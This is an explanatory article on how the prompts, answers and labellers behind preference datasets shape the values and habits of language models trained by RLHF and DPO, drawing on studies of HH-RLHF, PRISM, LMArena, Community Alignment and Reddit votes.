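# How the source of preference data shapes the values of AI models

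## How preference data is made and how it trains a model

Preference data consists of preference pairs. Each pair contains a prompt, two answers to it and a label that marks which answer the labeller, a person or a machine, judged better. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, collect many of these pairs and use them to train a model to favour the kind of answer that labellers preferred.

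Labellers have different tastes, follow different instructions, and see different prompts and answers. A dataset's source is the whole process that produced it: who wrote the prompts, what wrote the answers, who judged them and under what incentives. An imprint is a pattern in a model's behaviour traceable to the source of its preference data. For example, a model carries an imprint if it breaks every answer into bullet points because voters liked bullet points, or if it avoids any opinion on abortion because its labellers marked opinions down.

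### The stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a developer adjusts a language model to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous collection of web pages, papers and code. The Chinese company DeepSeek used more than 32 trillion tokens for each of the models in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Pretraining gives a model knowledge, including knowledge of things nobody wants it to repeat. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a misconception that half of all people believe. A developer wants the model to know about the misconception but not to assert it in half of its answers.

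The developer next uses supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate example answers so that it replies to a question instead of continuing the text. Later stages depend on SFT because reinforcement can only strengthen what a model already does some of the time. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a search agent whose queries, before any SFT, were all malformed. Every attempt failed the format check in the same way, so the reward stayed flat and there was nothing to reinforce. SFT also seems to set a good part of the values a model expresses, so the model usually already expresses some values when preference training begins.

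Preference optimisation then makes preferred answers more likely. Training also penalises the model for differing too much from the reference model, which is the model as it was before this stage. Developers use comparisons because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI's InstructGPT popularised in 2022. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as one of a group of related methods, some of which do not use a reward model.

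In the pipelines of 2026, preference data is one training signal among several. Where a program can check the result, as with a sum or a piece of code, developers prefer to reward correct answers directly. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes reinforcement learning that uses only such verifiable rewards, because every prompt has an unambiguous check. In *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA starts with verifiable rewards and ends with RLHF, to improve instruction-following and the general quality of interaction. For its successor, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA trained a separate "alignment teacher" mainly by RLHF, partly on newly collected preference data, and then distilled it into the final model alongside teachers for other skills. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek has the model itself grade answers against written rubrics, with only a small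 set of human annotations. Anthropic also uses a written specification of character. Its 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 gives the values in "Claude's constitution" as the aim of post-training, and its Alignment Science blog reports that training on documents about that constitution improved alignment in a way that lasted through reinforcement learning. The same system card still lists "preference selection" among the jobs of its crowd workers. The role of preference data has thus shrunk mostly on questions with a right answer. Tone, refusals and contested opinions still require somebody's judgement, given as labels or written into a rubric.

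### Three steps in making a dataset

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What’s In My Human Feedback?*, write the making of a preference dataset as a product of three probabilities:

$$\Pr(\text{prompt}) \times \Pr(\text{two answers} \mid \text{prompt}) \times \Pr(\text{label} \mid \text{prompt, two answers})$$

To make preference data, someone writes a prompt, such as "My sister wants to borrow money again. What should I tell her?" People or models produce two answers to it, and a labeller picks one. Whoever builds the dataset chooses the prompts, the source of the answers and the labellers separately, and each choice changes what a model can learn.

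The labels carry direct information about family and money only if the dataset includes prompts like this one. People often post such questions on advice forums, usually with a long history of the sister. A worker hired to probe a chatbot for dangerous content would be unlikely to type one, and a dataset of programming questions will not contain any. Without such prompts, the model falls back on earlier training or on what it generalises from other subjects.

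Suppose the prompt is in the dataset, and one model writes both answers. Both might advise a kind but firm refusal, one in prose and the other as a list. Votes on this pair can show which format people prefer but not what they think about family duty, no matter how many people vote. If one answer instead says to lend the money because she is family, and the other says to refuse because she has to manage on her own, the votes show something about people's values. Movva and colleagues use the term "measurable preference" for a feature on which the two answers differ.

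Two datasets show how much this step can matter. Participants in PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM's answers were drawn independently from 21 models at a high temperature, a setting that makes word choice more random. For Community Alignment, one model was prompted to give four answers with "diverse values". Movva and colleagues found that PRISM's answers differed mainly in style, tone and willingness to engage, while Community Alignment's differed in content, such as how much they stressed environmental concerns. They think the sampling method is the likely cause. The labellers' votes cannot explain the difference, since measurable preferences do not depend on the labels, but the two groups' prompts might account for some of it.

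Given the same two answers about the sister, a debt counsellor may favour the refusal and someone raised to put family first may favour the loan. The rating scale matters as well. In *Lecture 8* of his 2026 course on RLHF, Lambert contrasts a five-point scale, on which the labeller can call the answers about equal, with the eight-point scale of Anthropic's early research, which had no midpoint and forced the labeller to favour one answer. Most developers then reduce these ratings to a winner and a loser before training, so a slight preference counts as much as a strong one.

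An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which answer labellers chose, whether or not it was the reason for their choice. For example, if the answers that recommend lending money are also warmer, labellers may be choosing them for their warmth, but a model trained on the pairs can still learn generosity with money.

### From labels to a reward model

To train on the labels, a developer needs a link between choices and numbers. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each answer *y* to a prompt *x* has a score, or reward, *r*(*x*, *y*), and that the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other:

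$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big)$$

Here σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*<sup>−*z*</sup>). Equal scores give a probability of one half. Adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change the probability, so only the difference between them matters.

A reward model is a model trained to produce these scores. Developers often build it from the SFT model by adding a final layer that outputs a single number. With *y<sub>w</sub>* for the winning answer and *y<sub>l</sub>* for the losing one, training minimises the average of this loss over all pairs:

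$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If a reward model scores the winning answer 3 points above the losing one, its loss on that pair is about 0.05. If it scores the losing answer 3 points higher, the loss is about 3.05. When labellers disagree, the average loss is lowest at the score gap whose predicted probability matches their split. If 75% of them prefer answer A, that gap is ln 3, or about 1.10 points in A's favour, because σ(ln 3) = 0.75.

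The score doesn't record who disagreed or why, which is a serious problem when a developer pools labels from groups with conflicting tastes. Lambert objects more broadly that one number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone, length and much else. He points out that the theory justifying a single utility number assumes stable and consistent preferences, but people's preferences shift with framing and even during labelling. Developers use the scores anyway because they make optimisation tractable.

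### From a reward model to behaviour

In the reinforcement-learning stage the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, classically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. Left to itself this process would drift towards odd texts that the reward model happens to overrate, since its scores are reliable only for answers like those it saw in training. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for leaving the reference model. Writing π for the probabilities with which the new model gives each answer, and π<sub>ref</sub> for those of the reference model, the goal is to maximise

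$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets how much that movement costs. This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

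*Z*(*x*) only makes the probabilities add up to one. In words, the trained model gives each answer its old probability times exp(reward/β).

In the earlier example, labellers split 75 to 25 in favour of A, which gives a reward gap of ln 3. If A and B are the only possible answers, training multiplies the reference model's odds of picking A by exp(ln 3 / β), which is 9 when β = 0.5. A reference model that picked A half the time would therefore end up with odds of 9 to 1 and pick A 90% of the time, even though only 75% of labellers preferred it.

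The size of the effect depends heavily on β, and also on where the reference model began:

| β | Factor by which training multiplies the odds of A | Trained model picks A, if the reference picked it 50% of the time | Trained model picks A, if the reference picked it 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 9 | 90% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 59,049 | 99.998% | 99.98% |

If the penalty is strong, a model that initially favoured a different answer from the labellers' can still favour it after training, but the starting point hardly matters if the penalty is weak. In *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025) say that developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, which is a weak penalty. They calculate that at β = 0.1, an 80% majority turns into 99.9999% of answers. This is the theoretical optimum, and an actual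 training run may stop well short of it. Dropping the penalty altogether is worse, because the optimum then puts all probability on the single highest-scoring answer, a result that *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) discusses as "preference collapse".

Whether amplification does harm depends on why the minority disagreed. In HH-RLHF, an early Anthropic dataset, labellers disagree with each other on 37% of comparisons, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random error. Favouring the majority helps correct such errors. But if the 25% chose B because they hold a different view of what one owes a sister, training almost removes that view from the model's answers, and the labels don't show which case applies. Slocum and colleagues propose splitting the penalty in two, with one weight for staying close to the reference model and another for keeping answers varied. In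 theory, setting the second weight to 1 would make a model that started with no preference between the answers match the labellers' split. In their experiments, a compromise worked best, because answer quality fell when they pushed variety too far.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, skips the reward model by solving the policy formula for the reward, which turns out to be β times the logarithm of π/π<sub>ref</sub>, plus a term that is the same for both answers and cancels. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss gives a loss that trains the language model directly on the pairs:

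$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

In theory, DPO and PPO have the same optimum, so the amplification in the table applies to DPO as well. In practice, PPO trains a model on scored answers that the model writes during training, while DPO in its basic form uses a fixed set of answer pairs, which another model may have written.

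### Where the labels come from and where to look for an imprint

Five kinds of source supply most preference data:

- **Forum votes:** a dataset builder pairs two replies to the same post on a site such as Reddit and treats the one with more upvotes as the winner.
- **Chatbot users:** people compare answers to their own questions, as visitors to the public comparison site LMArena do.
- **Crowdworkers:** a company pays people, often through an outside vendor, to judge answers according to its instructions.
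- **Experts:** doctors, lawyers, programmers and other specialists judge answers in their own field.
- **AI models:** a model picks the better answer, as in the method that Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* describes, where a model compares answers against written principles and so replaces human feedback on harmlessness.

Developers freely mix preference data from different sources. For the reward model in *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA combined its own HelpSteer3 preference data with a subset of LMArena votes and a blend of synthetic safety data. Mixing makes it harder to tell which source caused a habit in the finished model.

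Researchers can look for the influence of a preference source in the labels, the reward model and the finished model. In the labels, they measure which features predict the winning answer. In the reward model, they test whether answers with a given feature score higher than otherwise similar answers without it. In the finished model, they compare its replies with those of a model that had the same training on a different source. Only this last comparison measures behaviour that users see, and it is the hardest to run on commercial systems because developers seldom publish their preference data or the instructions behind it. Lambert calls the path from specification to data to behaviour largely unaudited. A strong pattern in the labels can have little effect on behaviour if the reference model tends the other way or other training data outweighs it. When β is small, even a weak pattern can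 be amplified.

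## What different preference datasets reward, measured side by side

Movva and colleagues wanted to find patterns in preference data that nobody had thought to look for, whereas earlier studies usually tested a specific suspicion, such as that labellers favour long answers. They ran the same method on seven public datasets, so the sources can be compared directly. Paid workers labelled HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment, while the LMArena and Reddit pairs come from volunteers' votes. The other two datasets are PKU-SafeRLHF, which covers helpfulness and harmlessness, and the preference mixture behind the open Tulu 3 models. The researchers first removed all non-English prompts and questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics and code. These exclusions limit the comparison to taste and values, and leave out about two thirds of Community Alignment.

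### How the method works

The method first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of 1,536 numbers that represents the text's meaning. Subtracting the embedding of answer B from that of answer A gives a list that captures how the two differ, but people can't interpret it directly. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild this list from only 32 numbers, of which about four are non-zero for any given pair. Because so few are non-zero at once, each number tends to represent one feature, a difference that recurs across many pairs. The number's sign shows which answer has more of that feature. Movva and colleagues trained a separate autoencoder for each dataset. When they tried 128 numbers instead of 32, a larger share of the features were duplicates, and the features predicted the preference labels no better.

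To name each feature, the language model GPT-5 reads five pairs in which the feature is strong and writes a short description of what separates the answers, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model then reads 300 other pairs and judges which answer fits the description better. The researchers keep a description only if these judgements correlate significantly with the autoencoder's numbers, and on average about 20 of the 32 features pass. No step so far uses the labels, so a developer could draw up this list of the dataset's measurable preferences before paying anyone to label.

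Labels come in at the last step, a logistic regression for each feature:

$$\Pr(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma(\alpha + \beta_j z_j + \gamma\,\ell)$$

Here *z<sub>j</sub>* is the value of feature *j* for the pair, ℓ is the difference in word count between the answers, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. The coefficient β<sub>*j*</sub> measures how strongly the feature predicts the winner when length is held constant. Without the length term, the results for many datasets would mostly reflect labellers' preference for longer answers. Movva and colleagues convert each coefficient into a change in win rate. A change of +20 points means that, at equal length, an answer wins roughly 60% of the time when it shows the feature more than the other answer does, and roughly 40% when it shows the feature less.

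To see how much the features capture, the researchers also trained an ordinary reward model on each dataset and used its accuracy as an estimate of how predictable the labels are. Averaged over the five main datasets, the features achieved 67% of the reward model's gain in accuracy over guessing, but this share varied widely, with 93% on LMArena, 77% on PRISM and only 30% on HH-RLHF. Because these simple features miss most of what a reward model can learn from HH-RLHF, the results below for that dataset are the least complete.

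Two other checks involved people. Some Community Alignment labellers had explained their choices in writing, and 60% of their explanations matched at least one feature active in that pair of answers, compared with 33% when features were picked at random from the inactive ones. Three outside machine-learning researchers reviewed 47 features and found all of them understandable and 41 helpful.

The links between features and wins are correlational. An answer with headings may win because of the headings or because the models that write headings also write better answers, and the regression cannot separate the two explanations. A model can learn the feature either way, but claims about what labellers want depend heavily on which explanation is right. The feature descriptions are also rough. On Reddit, "long, detailed explanation or personal anecdote" gains 29 points while "detailed multi-sentence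 responses with explanations" loses 10. The autoencoder has presumably separated two kinds of detailed reply that the short descriptions don't distinguish.

### What the answers allow a dataset to measure

Labellers for PRISM and Community Alignment received the same instruction, but the two datasets' feature lists differ widely. Three of PRISM's 23 features concern whether the answer mentions being an AI. Others concern whether it engages with abortion, religion or the Israeli-Palestinian conflict at all, or consists only of "yes". Community Alignment's 31 features include luxury, food, technology, cultural heritage, social ties and respect for authority. A developer who wanted to know whether people prefer traditional advice would learn little from PRISM, even if its participants voted carefully.

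Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) built the Community Alignment dataset to solve this problem. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, they first measured how much people's preferences vary and whether model answers vary as much. They surveyed 15,000 people through the polling company YouGov, with a nationally representative sample of 3,000 in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom" or a request for productivity tips, and each participant saw 20. Every prompt came with four short answers. Two took opposite sides on some value, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from the model Llama 3.3 70B.

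Most of the prompts tested one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family, deference to authority) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (such as individual autonomy and tolerance). Zhang and colleagues scored each chosen answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on its dimension and averaged the scores for each person. In all five countries people clustered around the middle, but a substantial share fell clearly into each of the four combinations of values. On everyday prompts, most of the variation was between people in the same country, although countries differ widely on the same dimensions in the World Values Survey.

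The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models, 20 times each, and had GPT-4o compare every answer with the balanced one. GPT-4o was right 80–91% of the time on answers whose position the researchers already knew, depending on language and dimension. In English, almost every model fell in the secular-rational and self-expression corner. The region the models covered contained only 41% of the people. Models were somewhat more spread out in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some moved towards traditional and survival values. Raising the temperature did not reliably widen the range of values, because a model can phrase the same advice in many ways.

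The 41% figure comes from the main analysis, which excludes cases where participants picked Llama's default answer. They did so 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. Zhang and colleagues excluded these choices because the default answer usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, which gave that side two of the four options. Including them shifts people's scores towards self-expression, though many people still score on the survival side. The survey supports the claim that people vary more than models do, but it doesn't show that 59% of people are unhappy with what models currently write, and the popularity of the default answer is some evidence against that.

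### Making the answers differ on purpose

Zhang and colleagues next tested whether uniform answers actually prevent a model from learning a preference. They kept PRISM's opening prompts and replaced its human labellers with a GPT-4o judge that always preferred one value, for example the more traditional answer. A labeller this single-minded is about as easy to learn from as a labeller can be. Only the source of the answers varied:

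- Llama 3.3 70B wrote four answers independently of each other.
- PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 different models, stayed in place.
- Llama 3.3 70B wrote four answers together, under the instruction to "represent diverse values".

Zhang and colleagues call the last method negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. The instruction did not name the values under test. On the everyday prompts from the survey, sets of four independently sampled answers included at least one traditional answer 15% of the time and at least one survival-oriented answer 30% of the time. With the new instruction, these shares rose to 60% and 53%.

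The researchers trained two Llama models on each version of the data, using supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO (a form of reinforcement learning). They also tried showing the models ten examples in the prompt instead. The same judge compared the adapted models with the originals. After fine-tuning on independently sampled answers, the models beat the originals on the target value about as often as chance, even when the answers came from 21 models. After fine-tuning on the deliberately varied answers, they won about 70–90% of the time. The gain extended to secular-rational and self-expression values, which the models' answers already favoured.

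This is the best evidence in the comparison for the effect of a single step in making a dataset, since the prompts and the labeller stayed the same. The judge makes mistakes (it scored 86% on one dimension and 78% on the other against hand-labelled PRISM pairs), but the same judge handled all three versions, so its errors are unlikely to explain a gap this large. The 70–90% is probably higher than real labellers would produce, because people also care about accuracy and tone and don't apply one value to every question. A win shows that an answer was more traditional, for example, but not that it was more useful.

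Community Alignment applies the method. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the same five countries, hired through a data-labelling platform and paid by the hour. HH-RLHF has about 169,000 comparisons from 115 labellers, and PRISM has about 27,000 from 1,500. In the first turn of each Community Alignment conversation, three of the four answers come from the diverse-values instruction and the fourth is Llama's default. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see disagreement over identical answers, whereas HH-RLHF and PRISM have one labeller per prompt.

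### What labellers chose

The table lists some features that predicted the winning answer in each dataset, along with the change in win rate in percentage points, with answer length held equal. Each dataset has its own list of features, so similar entries in different rows are not exact equivalents.

| Dataset | More likely to win | More likely to lose |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity (+14); direct advice instead of a clarifying question (+7) | Going along with a violent or illegal request (−14); uncertainty or deflection (−14) |
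| PRISM | An informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement (+44); neutral, formal tone (+9) | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic (−14); asserting a definite opinion (−8) |
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31); cautious, noncommittal framing (−21); avoiding sexual content (−14) |
| Community Alignment | Concrete, practical suggestions (+36); actionable steps instead of advice about mindset (+17) | Prose instead of lists (−48); emphasis on sustainability (−34) |
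| Reddit | Concise, direct advice (+31); anecdotes or encouragement instead of guidance (+10); informal language or slang (+7) | A brief reply without substance (−12) |

Movva and colleagues found that labellers across the datasets favour answers that address the question directly, and that they favour structured formatting over paragraphs. Neither preference is surprising, and the researchers take finding them as a sign that the method works. But individual labellers in Community Alignment differ far more on formatting than on any other feature. An estimated 18% of them prefer paragraphs to lists, and a reward model that gives each answer a single score would apply the majority's preference to them too.

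Most other preferences are specific to one dataset. To compare the datasets directly, the researchers chose a set of general features and had a language model mark which answer showed each feature more in 10,000 random pairs from each dataset. Several features helped answers in some datasets and hurt them in others. Flippant jokes help an answer on Reddit and LMArena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone is a strong advantage on LMArena, but in PRISM it hurts an answer more than any other feature in the set. Reddit voters favour answers that take a critical stance and stress negative consequences, whereas Community Alignment labellers mark them down. In general, Reddit and LMArena reward similar features, and their preferences differ from those in HH-RLHF, PRISM and Community Alignment. Volunteers rated the answers in the first group and paid workers rated those in the second, though the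 two groups also differ in their prompts.

Some of these effects are small. In Reddit's feature list, giving a joke instead of advice is worth about 3 points, which may be noise. The effects of refusal are much larger. HH-RLHF labellers preferred answers that declined violent or illegal requests, and in PKU-SafeRLHF an answer that fulfilled a harmful request lost 34 points. LMArena voters, however, penalized refusal more than any other feature. Movva and colleagues read the pairs where this feature was strongest and found that the refusals were mostly correct responses to toxic requests, while the winning answers often contained the unsafe material. Voters also preferred answers with sexual content, and this held after the researchers removed every pair in which either answer explicitly refused. The effect is concentrated in few enough pairs that reversing the labels on 1,000 of them made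 a reward model much safer.

PRISM doesn't clearly support either side of this disagreement. Its participants disliked answers that declined to take any position and answers that asserted one too firmly. They wanted the model to discuss abortion or religion even-handedly. Declining to discuss abortion and declining to help with a burglary are both refusals, but labellers can reasonably treat them differently. A single "refusal rate" computed across datasets would mix the two.

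### When a label looks like a value

The 34-point penalty on sustainability in Community Alignment is one of the largest effects in the comparison, probably because the labellers were rejecting answers that strayed from the question. One person asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer recommended renting or thrift shopping because sustainability should come first. Another asked for help building a first website and received advice about hosting companies that run on renewable energy. It is doubtful that the labellers care little about the environment, since 75% of them describe themselves as politically centre or left-leaning.

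The sampling method may well have contributed. A model told to write answers with diverse values has to express them even when the question is about clothes or websites, and the result can be a lecture. If so, answers that emphasise other themes should lose too, and several do. Answers gained 20 points by not emphasising community, 19 by not emphasising technological solutions and 14 by avoiding an economic framing. In at least one exception, answers that promoted traditional, cautious choices gained 17 points, perhaps because cautious advice is often practical too. Deliberate variety lets a dataset measure values it would otherwise miss, but it also creates pairs in which the sentence that expresses a value is irrelevant to the question.

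Labellers' values also affect the sustainability penalty. Its size varied significantly with their politics and country, which would be odd if only relevance mattered. Labellers could also favour sustainability when it suited the question. One said they preferred an answer about paella in Barcelona because of its local and sustainable ingredients.

A reward model trained on these pairs could learn to mark down sustainability in general, even in answers about home insulation, where the subject is relevant. Movva and colleagues warn of this risk but did not test whether it happens. They describe a similar problem in HH-RLHF, where labellers disliked uncertainty and deflection. The labellers may have wanted a helpful answer wherever one was possible, but a model could learn never to sound unsure. One remedy is to add pairs that contradict the broader rule, such as prompts about energy use where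 the better answer discusses the environment.

### An audit by category of value

In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) instead fixed the list of values in advance. They searched journals of philosophy, ethics and science studies for work on human values, narrowed about 2,300 articles to 120, and grouped the values in those articles into seven categories: information seeking; wisdom and knowledge; duty and accountability; civility and tolerance; empathy and helpfulness; well-being and peace; and justice, human rights and animal rights. They describe this taxonomy as primarily Western.

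Five researchers assigned one category to each of 6,501 conversations from HH-RLHF, after a trial on 200 conversations in which they agreed closely (0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement). Information seeking took 37% and wisdom and knowledge 31%. Justice and rights came last with 3%. The team then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to the whole of HH-RLHF, to OpenAI's WebGPT Comparisons, which consists of answers to questions that a model researched on the web, and to Alpaca GPT-4-LLM, a set of instructions with answers. In a check of 500 classifications, people agreed with 84%. The shares for three of the seven categories were:

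| Category | HH-RLHF, preferred answers | HH-RLHF, rejected answers | WebGPT Comparisons | Alpaca GPT-4-LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisdom and knowledge | 33.84% | 33.71% | 78.17% | 66.56% |
| Information seeking | 31.71% | 31.82% | 5.67% | 26.45% |
| Justice and rights | 1.76% | 1.76% | 0.04% | 0.17% |

Obi and colleagues conclude that the datasets lean towards providing information and contain too little about justice, well-being and civic life. This conclusion needs a narrower reading, because the columns for preferred and rejected answers in HH-RLHF are nearly identical, and they should differ at least a little if the categories captured what labellers valued. They are so similar probably because the classifier received the prompt together with the answer and read at most 128 tokens of each conversation. The two versions of an HH-RLHF conversation are identical up to the final reply,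 so in longer conversations the classifier may never have reached the part that differed. For WebGPT the team used only the first answer in each pair, whether or not it had won, and for Alpaca they used one answer per instruction, so neither analysis involves anyone's preference.

The audit measures the subject matter of the datasets. A question about where to get a flu vaccination counts as information seeking, and a question about which branch of the military is largest counts as wisdom. Justice and rights make up 0.04% of WebGPT Comparisons, which would be about eight of its 19,578 items. The dataset rarely covers the topic, but nothing in the audit shows that labellers voted against justice when it came up.

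### How far prompts explain the differences

The same caution applies to the contrasts between datasets. Movva and colleagues controlled for length but not for the prompt, so each dataset's labellers judged jokes, refusals and criticism in reply to different requests. A flippant reply to a user who wants to rob a dentist, as in HH-RLHF, differs from a flippant reply to a light-hearted Reddit post. The difference in prompts could account for some of the change in sign for jokes, even if the same people had labelled both datasets.

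When the researchers added information about the prompt to the answer embeddings, predictions of the winner hardly improved on average, though they improved modestly for HH-RLHF. Prompts may still matter, because an answer usually reveals what the question was, and prompts within a dataset tend to resemble each other. The result shows that a separate record of the prompt adds little to predictions within one dataset, but not how LMArena voters would have judged HH-RLHF's conversations.

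There is good evidence that preferences also depend on who is choosing. In the YouGov survey, participants chose among identical answers to identical prompts and still differed widely. In Community Alignment, the preference for lists varied with age, gender and education. But variation within a population doesn't show that two labelling pools would differ from each other. The five countries in the survey were similar, which is a reason to doubt that recruiting elsewhere would by itself change the labels much, at least for everyday questions.

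It is especially hard to tell how much of the refusal gap comes from the prompts and how much from the people, because LMArena voters write their own prompts. Someone who asks for an explicit story presumably wants one and will vote against a model that withholds it. A worker who types a dangerous request to test a model has no use for the answer and loses nothing by rewarding a refusal. This difference would remain even if the prompts were identical. To separate the causes, researchers would have to give both groups the same pairs and also vary whether the labellers had asked the questions themselves, which none of these three studies did.

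How much of a dataset's effect comes from its prompts, its answers or its labellers' tastes matters mainly to developers who want to change one of them, since anyone who trains on the dataset as it stands gets all three together. Hiring professional labellers to judge LMArena's prompts, for example, might remove most of the penalty on refusals or only some of it, and nobody can predict which from the existing measurements.

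## Votes on public forums

Forum datasets come from conversations that people had for reasons other than training a model. A dataset builder uses a post as the prompt and, of two replies, labels the one with more net votes (upvotes minus downvotes) as the winner. The labels cost almost nothing and number in the millions, but the builder can't control who voted, what they saw first or why they voted as they did.

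Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used such data in a method called preference-model pretraining. Human comparisons of model answers were scarce and expensive, so they first trained the reward model on millions of pairs from StackExchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), Reddit and Wikipedia edits, and then on the comparisons they cared about. The extra stage helped even when they had only 500 or 5,000 of those comparisons. Winner-loser pairs worked better than full rankings, and most later work has used pairs.

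### Turning votes into pairs

A reply posted in the first hour has more time to collect votes than one posted the next day, so a higher score may only reflect longer exposure. The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) uses timestamps to address this. It has 385,563 pairs of replies from 18 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, on subjects from baking to legal advice. SHP includes a pair only if the reply with the higher score was posted no earlier than the other, so a head start can't explain the higher score. The post must also have a score of at least 10 and each reply at least 2. The dataset excludes edited posts, adult content, and replies by moderators or by the person who asked.

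The rule discards a lot of good evidence. If the best reply in a thread was also the first, the rule excludes every comparison it won. The remaining pairs overrepresent late replies that overtook earlier ones, and the people who wrote the late replies may have read the earlier ones and improved on them.

Other papers use different rules. *COMPO* (Kumar, Park et al., 2024) uses the timestamp rule but also requires the winner to have at least twice the loser's votes, and it keeps at most five pairs per thread. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin et al., 2025) pairs randomly chosen replies that have different net votes, counts the asker's acceptance of an answer as one extra upvote, and describes no correction for time.

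All of these labels discard the size of the lead. Cho, Park and Lee (2024), in *VPO*, give an example from SHP in which someone asks whether other people also cut the sugar in recipes. A reply explaining that sugar balances the rich ingredients has 101 votes. Three replies from people who cut the sugar themselves have 15, 14 and 9. A winner-loser label treats 15 against 14 exactly like 101 against 9. Cho and colleagues replace it with an estimated probability that the first reply is better:

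$$\hat{p} = \frac{v_1 + c}{v_1 + v_2 + 2c}$$

Here *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> are the two vote counts, and *c* sets how many votes it takes to move the estimate away from one half. With *c* = 1, the estimate is 0.91 for 101 votes against 9 and 0.52 for 15 against 14. The formula treats the scores as votes in a head-to-head contest, but a reader can upvote both replies or never scroll down to one of them.

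In the paper's experiments on SHP, a LLaMA 7B model trained with ordinary DPO beat its SFT version 42% of the time, while one trained with the vote-based targets beat it 52% of the time. A version of DPO that ignored the votes and assumed the same error rate for every pair reached 48%, so most of the gain seems to come from treating all the labels as less reliable. With a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, the vote-based targets made almost no difference.

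It is also unclear whether builders should drop pairs in which one response won narrowly. Stanford's builders got higher accuracy on most cooking questions when they trained only on pairs with at least a twofold lead. But Wang and colleagues sorted StackExchange pairs by the size of the lead and found no consistent advantage for pairs with large leads.

### Who votes, and on what

Forum members differ from the general public. According to Stanford's documentation, Reddit's users are disproportionately male and come mostly from developed, Western, English-speaking countries. The dataset covers only 18 subreddits, which narrows the group further to people who follow forums such as askengineers or askphilosophy.

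A few of those members do most of the voting. *Cura* (He, Gordon and colleagues, 2023) studied 1,966,122 votes by Reddit users who had chosen to make their votes public. The most active 10% of these users cast 86% of the votes, and 74% of all votes were upvotes. The exact figure of 86% may not carry over to SHP, because the votes were on posts, not replies, and people who publish their votes may be unusual. A forum score is also a fairly poor guide to what any one member likes. *Cura* tried to predict the votes of particular users with varied identities and politics. The community's majority vote matched theirs 65.9% of the time, compared with 82% for a model that had learned from each person's past votes.

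Moderators remove some replies before many readers can vote on them. StackExchange has few very short replies, which Wang and colleagues attribute to its strict moderation, and answers on askhistorians are expected to cite sources. If moderators delete one-line jokes, a reward model learns nothing about such jokes from that forum, even if the forum's members strongly dislike them. Wang and colleagues also could not make preference pairs from a large part of StackExchange, because most posts have only one reply and many replies have no upvotes.

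Timestamps don't fully correct for the effect of visibility on votes. Reddit usually puts high-scoring replies near the top, so a late reply that gets a few quick votes may soon have more readers than the older replies below it.

### Herding

Voters can see how others have voted, and this affects their own votes. A high score might mean that a comment is good or that early votes attracted more votes, and ordinary voting records can't separate the two. *Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a randomised experiment on a news site that works much like Reddit. The experiment lasted five months and covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. The researchers changed some comments' ratings at random, so differences in quality could not explain any later differences in voting.

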